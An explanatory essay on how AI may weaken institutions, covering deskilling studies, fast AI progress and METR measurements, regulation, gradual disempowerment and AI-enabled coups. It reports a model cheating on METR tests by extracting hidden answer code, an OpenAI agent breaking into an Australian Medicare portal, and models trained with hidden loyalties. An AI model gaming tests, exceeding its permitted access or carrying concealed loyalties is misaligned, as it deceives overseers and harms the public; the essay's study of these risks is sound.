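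They present the loss of expertise as unavoidable. When the AI is right, staff get less practice and have less to teach their successors. When it is wrong, staff have to find and fix the mistake, or it spreads. This shows some harm in both cases, but not that the harm outweighs the benefits. If software speeds up diagnosis at a hospital while its doctors get worse at diagnosing without it, the hospital might cure more patients than before, or fewer.

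The same reasoning would seem to count against the pocket calculator. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, discussed whether loss of skill through AI differs from the effects of earlier technological changes. One plausible difference is that AI can take over more of a task. A calculator does the multiplication but leaves its user to decide what to multiply, whereas a chatbot can choose the method, carry it out and write up the result.

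### A newspaper and its readers

Journalists check facts, publish corrections and tell people things they would rather not hear. Hartzog and Silbey fear that cheap AI-generated articles and videos will take up the attention this work needs, since refuting a false story takes far more effort than inventing one. In newsrooms, managers who have software that drafts plausible copy are tempted to do without reporters who know what to ask and are willing to anger powerful people by asking it.

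The isolation they describe also affects readers. A local paper gives everyone in a town the same unwelcome facts to argue about. If each resident instead gets a chatbot summary that suits his tastes and tends to confirm his views, neighbours have less to discuss, and a paper that contradicts them may seem merely unpleasant.

Hartzog and Silbey don't measure this effect on readers. Their figures on cooperation come from a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes no sense or creates more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 54 percent came to see the sender as less creative, 50 percent as less capable and 42 percent as less trustworthy. These are opinions, and recipients might have judged a colleague just as harshly for careless work done without AI. The survey suggests that AI can damage relations between people who still have to work together, which is a smaller harm than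 replacing those relations.

### What studies have measured

Loss of skill is the part of the argument with the best evidence, and some of the clearest comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were now missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

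The doctors were experienced, so lack of training doesn't explain the result. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire, so the doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention because they were used to a prompt. That would be just as bad for the patient, but easier for a hospital to fix.

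The evidence on office work is weaker. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025), which Hartzog and Silbey cite, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The first finding may be because people trust AI most with tasks that need little thought, and a survey can't show that anyone's ability declined. The economist Fourie predicts that people who delegate their writing will produce better work with AI but become less able to write without it. The gap between strong and weak writers would then narrow in the work they submit and widen in what they can write unaided. Fourie derives this prediction from a model and states it in a testable form.

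None of this work measured the decline of an institution. To conclude from a drop in doctors' detection rates that a hospital will fail, one has to assume that the hospital doesn't notice or doesn't respond. It could schedule regular examinations without the software, or leave the software on all the time, which would make unaided skill matter less. Hartzog and Silbey's worry about adaptation would remain, because a system built on past cases needs someone who can recognise a new kind of case.

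### Trust fell before chatbots arrived

Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". Their main source on civic life, Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, dates Americans' withdrawal from their communities to the last third of the twentieth century. Trust in universities had also fallen by the time chatbots began to spread. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education dropped from 57 percent in 2015 to 36 percent in 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. It then rose to 42 percent in 2025, while chatbots were spreading through universities.

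Chatbots can't have caused most of the loss of trust in institutions, because it came before them. Older kinds of AI may have contributed, since Hartzog and Silbey count facial recognition and automated content moderation as AI, and both were in use well before 2022. Public confidence can also recover while competence declines, because few poll respondents can judge how well a university trains its researchers.

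Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, argues that the disregard for roles and hierarchy that Hartzog and Silbey expect from AI was already present in 2020. That year, reporters at the *New York Times* criticised the editor of the paper's separate opinion pages, and the publisher gave in to them. Horwitz thinks AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. His evidence is a handful of episodes, which other people would interpret differently. Even if he is right, AI could still speed up the decline enough that the institutions can't be saved.

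### Perlman's objection to the method

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* in January 2026. He argues that any claim that AI destroys an institution depends on a comparison, and that Hartzog and Silbey never state their baseline. According to his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, their baseline seems to be ideal institutions, with courts that guarantee accountability and universities that pursue free inquiry. Real courts and universities fall short of this. Perlman thinks this problem affects their treatment of each institution, leading them to overstate some risks and miss faults that AI might mitigate. He grants that they acknowledge present weaknesses but wants them to ask how bad these are and when AI would help.

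His objection is most persuasive when applied to legal advice. A chatbot that makes mistakes is worse than a competent lawyer, but for many people the alternative is no help at all. Surveys cited by the federal judge Stephanos Bibas found that nearly 30 percent of Americans' legal needs go unmet. In the American Arbitration Association's *GPT-5 and the Future of Legal AI in Today’s Law and Regulation*, a speaker puts Perlman's question to critics of two judges who withdrew opinions containing AI errors, asking how much human error courts already tolerate. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the effect on other people waiting for the courts. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, warns that people may lose in the delivery of justice what they gain in access to it.

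Perlman thinks "death sentence" and utopia are both simplifications, and he does not predict that AI will be good for institutions. He recommends examining actual institutions, distinguishing between uses of AI, and weighing benefits against drawbacks. He disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text", though he says he conceived nearly all the points himself. Horwitz adds that Suffolk is enthusiastic about AI, but neither this enthusiasm nor Perlman's use of Claude makes the objection wrong.

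The objection is weaker against the tax bill example. The real IRS makes mistakes, but federal law requires its notices to describe the basis for the tax it claims. An agency that gave no reasons would be worse than the real IRS, so Hartzog and Silbey don't need to compare it with an ideal one. Perlman's question is stronger when AI gives people something they lacked than when it replaces something they had.

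Horwitz regards the question "compared to what?" as somewhat beside the point. He suggests that Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey may be making a precautionary argument that a catastrophic and irreversible danger justifies action before anyone can weigh each use. That would answer Perlman only if the damage can't be undone. This could most plausibly happen if a profession stopped teaching beginners for a generation, because the people who could have taught them would retire. But the profession would also have many years to notice the problem.

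Hartzog and Silbey did not soften their verdict after Perlman's response. Their abstract, revised in June 2026, still contains the phrase "death sentence" and gives no baseline. They agree with him that slow and expensive institutions lose public trust and need fixing, but they deny that AI is the fix and expect it to do substantial harm even in the best conditions.

### Whether the argument covers all AI

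Hartzog and Silbey condemn "current AI systems" in their abstract, but in the body of the article they call the three effects inevitable once AI is everywhere in an institution. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises their work and asks them to add "Generative" to the title, because their argument applies to present approaches and not every possible one. But that title would be too narrow, because it would leave out facial recognition and the software used to accuse the Dutch parents.

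Better models would help with some of their complaints and make others worse. They mention Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration that, according to employees, invents studies. A more reliable Elsa would leave staff with fewer errors to fix but also less reason to practise reading studies themselves, so the loss of skill could get worse. Greater accuracy alone also wouldn't give a taxpayer an explanation of why she owes money.

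Their remedies are milder than their diagnosis. They dismiss ethics principles and individual consent as half measures and call for outright bans, but their examples are bans on facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. Neither would keep a chatbot out of a court or a classroom. Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed this mismatch, along with the case for tools built for a particular institution instead of general-purpose ones. If such tools can avoid the damage, the harm comes from today's products and how offices use them, and isn't inevitable. AI as Normal Technology, a project that studies how AI spreads, likewise concludes that the outcome in law depends on how institutions respond.

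Hartzog and Silbey themselves give an example of a profession pushing back. When legal database companies offered law schools cheap access on condition that they train students on the products, legal academics built free public databases.

An experiment in Turkey suggests that redesigning a chatbot can largely prevent it from harming students' learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent lower in a later exam that everyone took without it. Others used a version of the same model that withheld answers and gave hints prepared with teachers. They scored 127 percent higher in practice, and about the same in the exam as students who had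 practiced without AI.

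## The case that AI advances faster than institutions can respond

A school that finds a chatbot harming its pupils can test another design for a year and keep whichever works better. This only helps if the technology stays roughly the same during that year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that institutions may soon lack the time for such trials. They think AI systems will probably take over most of the thinking that research requires, and that a century's worth of new technology could then arrive in less than ten years. Part of this would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

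### A hundred years in ten

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The speed would matter because people would still think, argue and vote at their normal pace. For them it would be like living through the real century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables wouldn't speed up either. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

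They expect a speed-up because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. When they wrote, the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, companies could run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. If people do 100 units of research in a year and AI does 1, the total is 104 + 25 = 129 units a year later and 108 + 625 = 733 the year after that. AI's contribution would therefore look negligible until shortly before it exceeded the human contribution.

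More research doesn't bring new technology in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The formula divides by A^β because people make the easy discoveries first. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate work. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, both taken from studies of past growth, a 4 percent annual rise in research effort sustains technological growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. Ten times that rate for a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or almost ten-million-fold in a decade.

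This leaves a wide margin for error, but the model includes only thinking as an input to research. Drug trials also have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and a laboratory can run only a limited number of experiments at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance fast enough to raise the average, and that AI could design far better experiments. In a footnote they try an alternative model, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then produces only slightly more than the target of ten times normal growth. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", so their conclusion depends heavily on how much of research consists of waiting.

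AI progress might also speed itself up, as better systems find better algorithms for building their successors. It would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is about as likely as not, and their cautious scenario does not depend on this acceleration.

### Problems that later AI could not solve

If AI systems become far more capable than people and do as people intend, they could presumably help with whatever problems remain. This might suggest that keeping AI under control is the only problem worth preparing for. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. For example, searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon search much faster.

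Other problems would arise before AI is advanced enough to help solve them. A president or a company head could use moderately capable AI to seize power. More advanced AI might later be able to work out how to restore the constitution, but whoever seized power would control that AI. Some remedies also take years, even with good advice, because countries have to negotiate treaties and officials serve fixed terms.

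A few bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. China and the United States might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything, so they could agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. (It might also break an agreement it had already signed, so the bargain needs some means of enforcement.)

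MacAskill and Moorhouse want institutions to prepare for fast progress, though they don't claim it would be worse than slow progress. For instance, they suggest letting civil servants in sensitive jobs use the strongest models and agreeing on a "trigger point" at which everyone accepts that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A government could act on such a trigger only if someone could measure it.

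### How METR measures AI progress

The best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and growth has probably sped up since. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80 percent of the time.

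*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that quickly went out of date. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, which Anthropic released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take this figure literally, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new model's horizon could be barely longer than the old one's or 13 times as long. The range is wide because METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long a person would take to do them. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

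Models also cheat in tests. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

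### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly improving itself). METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release to help judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR had ten business days and used five tasks.

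METR also worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to results from unreleased models. Its report of 5 November, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

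The two findings are closer than they seem, because METR's range includes 1.5. METR also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released. But outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR warns that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

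Naam has evidence against this case. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's measure implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He has little comparable data for Anthropic, which has released less detail.

Naam and METR may both be right, because an assistant that can't finish a long project alone can still save researchers a lot of time. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI in this way. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the speed-up will keep growing. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Doubling the pace at one AI company is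 also a much smaller change than MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, in which technology as a whole advances ten times as fast.

### What happens while a legislature makes one law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months later. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles ten times in that period, a 1,024-fold increase. Models that could handle one-hour tasks at the start could handle tasks requiring about half a year of full-time work by the end. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 52-fold, and the later models could handle tasks requiring a little over a week of work. The two doubling times therefore give results that differ about twentyfold over the time it took one law to enter into force.

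European lawmakers didn't necessarily face 52 times as much pressure, or 1,024 times. A legislature has to act when AI does something that existing law handles badly, and a longer horizon may or may not lead to that. A ban on fraud applies whether the fraudster's software can work alone for an hour or a month. Chatbots only had to write passable complaints for people to file twice as many lawsuits without a lawyer. Raising the horizon from 12 hours to 24 wouldn't add to those filings unless agents began to conduct whole cases. Lawmakers need new rules more urgently for sexual images of real people, which anyone can generate in seconds, than for many tasks that are harder for AI.

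The horizon also describes software tasks under test conditions, and firms can take years to put a new capability to use. Lawmakers revised the 2021 text during the 40 months. ChatGPT came out about 19 months after the proposal, and they added rules for general-purpose AI models before passing the Act. The harm from a delay also depends on how a law is drafted. A rule that makes a company liable for damage its system causes may last for decades, whatever new models can do.

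### Ninety-two days in Australia

An incident in 2026 shows how long it can take a government to learn that an AI agent has breached one of its systems. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records.

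After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past agent runs and discovered the breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that the agency Services Australia uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

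News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done, for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told the government, and for nine the news was passing through the bureaucracy. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A legal duty to report would shorten only the 29 days, since a company can't report what it hasn't found. Shortening the 54 requires better monitoring by the company or by the agency that runs the portal.

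The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the hack's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which also describes the portal as outdated. The same three months could matter much more if an agent were changing benefit payments. Attackers are also getting faster. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in "months, not years", according to Information Age.

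Once ministers knew, they moved quickly by the standards of government. On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The recommendations include a new regulator, deadlines for reporting incidents, and work on a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

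### Laws that change faster than people can read them

Legislatures could try to keep up by having AI write the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers what would happen to law if AI agents could outperform people at most kinds of thinking. Such agents would have to obey the law, or at least would act in ways that comply with it or break it. They would also use the law, for instance by signing contracts, and would write, interpret and enforce it. A city in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated it will do so nationally.

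Kolt argues that if AI agents produce rules at superhuman speed, people may be unable to know what the law is at a given time. Suppose a city's AI revises its 20-page food safety code every week to reflect the latest inspections. A café owner would have to read more than 1,000 pages a year to be sure her kitchen was legal. Even if each revision improved the code, she would be unable to plan, because a refrigerator she bought in March might break the rules in April. Kolt adds that judges' opinions might rest on reasoning no human could follow, and that some rules might require precautions no human could take. If rules adjusted to each situation in real time, they would no longer be general or public, and he thinks they would amount to arbitrary power.

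AI enforcement would make this worse. People can live with more rules than they can read partly because the police don't catch every breach. Kolt warns that AI could make enforcement nearly perfect, which would punish trivial offences and leave no room for civil disobedience.

Drafting a law quickly doesn't bring it into force quickly. A council that receives 50 AI-written bills still has to vote on them, so Kolt's scenario requires someone to let AI systems adopt rules as well as draft them. People already rely on lawyers and officials to tell them what the law requires, and a chatbot could tell the café owner which two sentences had changed this week. But she would then depend on one AI system to explain what another had decided. A simpler safeguard would be a waiting period that gave people, say, 60 days to read a rule and object before it took effect, deliberately giving up much of the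 speed.

### Calls to slow down, and the answers

Another way to close the gap is to slow AI. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for this in a letter. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AI executives as jointly calling for a slowdown.

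President Trump rejected guardrails on AI within days and later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a plan for the firms to police themselves. The United States also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, but neither measure limits how fast a company may advance its AI.

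The companies' own restraint hasn't lasted long. OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in late September, then launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

### Binding rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act is in force, but many of its obligations don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The same law bans AI-generated child sexual abuse images and non-consensual sexual images from 2 December 2026. The last of the high-risk duties will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act.

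US states have gone further than Congress. Kolt notes that laws in California and New York cover the risk that an advanced model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The British government's list of its AI work, published in September, contained no bill on the most advanced models. Since July, China has had rules for AI services that imitate human companions.

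Australia has promised more than it has enacted. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for "significant penalties", but for now AI companies decide whether to disclose an incident like the Medicare breach, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. HeadTopics says that the AI agent involved broke no current law, though nobody has tested this in court. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

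### What haste and delay would cost

Making laws quickly has risks too. The Australian government wants companies to report cyber incidents and misbehaving models promptly, which seems sensible after a delay of 29 days but could produce more reports than a new regulator can handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million broke some instruction, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and the regulator could miss another incident like the Medicare one among them. Requiring reports only of serious harm would avoid this, but it might have let OpenAI keep quiet about the Medicare incident, where the harm was minor. Lawmakers need time, and probably some mistakes, to find the right threshold. The postponement in Europe suggests that passing a law early doesn't guarantee that anyone will be ready to apply it.

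Slowing AI would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to bring medical advances and much higher incomes, and they cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. Delaying a cure by a year means another year of deaths from the disease. If careful companies slowed down alone, others could overtake them, so Amodei wants coordination between companies and between countries.

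Any agreement to limit the pace of AI progress would also need a way to detect cheating. METR spent 11 weeks inside a company that had invited it, and could conclude only that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier rate. A company that had promised not to exceed 1.5 times that rate could cite the same evidence to claim it had complied.

The Australian government could fix some delays without a new law or any slowdown in AI. For example, Services Australia checked its inbox for security warnings once a day, and a warning it had confirmed on a Tuesday didn't reach the prime minister's office until that Saturday.

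## The case that institutions could stop depending on people

AI systems could have passed OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach to Australia's prime minister in minutes instead of nine days. They could take over much of a government department's other work, and a government that used them everywhere would be faster and probably cheaper to run. It would also need far fewer people, which some researchers think is the danger.

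The argument starts from the leverage people have because governments and companies need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and voters. Nurses can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official who gets an unlawful order can leak it or deliberately lose the file. People rarely have to do these things because leaders know they might and try to avoid provoking them.

If AI systems did this work, people could keep their legal rights and still lose influence. Dockers would still have the right to strike if their port were automated, but a strike would no longer delay any ships.

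This could happen without anyone intending it, as one employer after another replaced staff to save money. A small group could also cause it deliberately, by using AI to take power that would once have required the help of thousands of people.

### How people could lose influence without anyone planning it

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe the unplanned version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think governments, economies and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, which keeps them responsive to human needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

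In the economy, competition pushes companies to replace people with AI. Suppose a haulage company keeps its human dispatchers while its rivals let AI systems plan routes and negotiate prices. It loses customers, so it lets the dispatchers go. Later it also dismisses the managers who decide which markets to enter, because they slow the AI systems down. Any one dismissal has little effect on the public. But if most employers do the same, wages make up a shrinking share of total income, and companies have less reason to produce what wage earners want.

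Culture has also depended on people. A belief that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them, which kept cultures within limits that people could survive. If AI systems wrote most of the songs, stories and political arguments, and the economy no longer needed productive humans, those limits would disappear. Tom Davidson calls this argument a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that dispute much else in the paper.

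The state would also depend less on people if it drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing, administration and legal drafting. Ministers would still sign bills, but they might rely on AI for advice on which bills to pass, how to word them and what existing law says. Few human officials would be left to give a second opinion.

Each loss makes the others more likely. People without wages have less to spend on newspapers, campaigns and legal challenges, so the owners of AI have more say over what the public hears and what parliament does. A parliament that listens mainly to those owners may then change tax and labour law in their favour, causing more people to lose their wages. If people also came to believe that human interference only makes AI decisions worse, they might vote to hand more decisions over to AI.

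Davidson asks why the same connections wouldn't protect people. Voters have influence at the start and could use it to defend their incomes, and people with incomes would pay for a culture they like. The connections could work in either direction. Competition pushes employers, publishers and governments to replace people, but nobody has estimated whether this pressure would be stronger than the voters' resistance.

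In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and dockers can strike over machines that the port hasn't bought yet. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI. His evidence is a set of historical analogies, which he offers as a guide to recurring patterns and not as forecasts. They make a smooth decline less plausible, but they are less reassuring about the outcome, because the possibilities he thinks others have ignored include major social conflict.

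A large loss of influence might also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation) to 1 (strong influence). It treats the probability of losing that influence permanently as a separate quantity. A country under military occupation would score low, yet its people might regain their influence within a decade. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and any realistic way to recover it. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous.

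### What oil money did in Norway and Oman

Some governments already get much of their income without their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare a future economy based on AI with these "rentier states", whose income comes largely from oil, gas or minerals. They argue that a state that taxes engineers has a reason to build schools, whereas a state that sells oil needs only enough skilled workers to extract it and get it to port. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

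Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of this incentive. Oil companies still need some staff, and oil runs out, so even a rentier state has a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the remaining staff, along with soldiers and civil servants, and it keeps improving. A common objection is that people will always want humans for certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine agree that parents will want human teachers, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to pay for them.

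Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Drago and Laine report that about 30 percent of its state revenue comes from oil and that its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

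Norway's example is encouraging for countries that are democracies before AI transforms their economies. But even if 30 percent of Norway's revenue comes from oil, much of the rest comes from people's work and spending. Norway has also always needed its citizens as soldiers, nurses and tax inspectors. It has shown that a democracy can manage a windfall, but managing an economy that can do without most of its workers is harder.

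Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, even though its autocratic rulers had oil and so should have had little reason to care for their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, where these deaths fell only from 263 to 109 and most people stayed extremely poor. Both countries were desperately poor when their long-serving autocrats took power. Their resource incomes were also about the same, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, so oil income can't explain the difference.

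Eibl and Hertog explain it by the threats each ruler faced. An autocrat who fears a revolt provides schools and hospitals to placate people. Drago and Laine accept this account of Oman but don't expect such fears to protect people from a government with advanced AI. They think such a government could detect nearly every serious threat and use cheap autonomous drones to make an armed uprising hopeless. Both predictions concern technology that doesn't exist yet. In any case, Omanis got their hospitals without getting control over the sultan. A rich state that lived on AI revenue might likewise treat people generously for decades while leaving them no way to object if it stopped.

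*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but exaggerates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The child mortality figures for Oman are hard to reconcile with that claim. The paper proposes taxing AI use by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense on the paper's reasoning, but the tax would also make the state's budget more like a rentier state's, since the money would come from AI rather than people. How well the tax protected citizens would depend largely on whether the law gave them a claim to the money that a later government could not easily cancel.

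This is partly why *The Intelligence Curse* warns that better institutions alone would not be stable. Drago and Laine want strong democratic institutions, and also want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. If people remain worth employing, even a government that isn't virtuous has a reason to care about them. Competition again makes this difficult, because a tool that helps a worker do her job keeps her employable only until a cheaper system can do the job without her.

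### How a small group could seize power

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to guard buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, he fails. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse. They name three conditions that would make a coup easier.

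AI systems might obey whoever holds an office. Armed forces and ministries may prefer systems that obey their chief without argument, since disobedient software sounds dangerous. If a commander-in-chief ordered the arrest of members of parliament, such a system would carry out an order that human soldiers could refuse.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A few senior people at a developer, or intruders with access to its computers, might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. It could behave well in tests and in daily use until ministries, banks and armies relied on it. If such models helped build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

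Finally, a few people could have access to far better AI than anyone else. Companies already use some models internally before releasing them. This early access matters little when each model is slightly better than the last, but in an intelligence explosion it could give the head of one company, or a president in charge of a national AI project, the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons engineers who work for nobody else.

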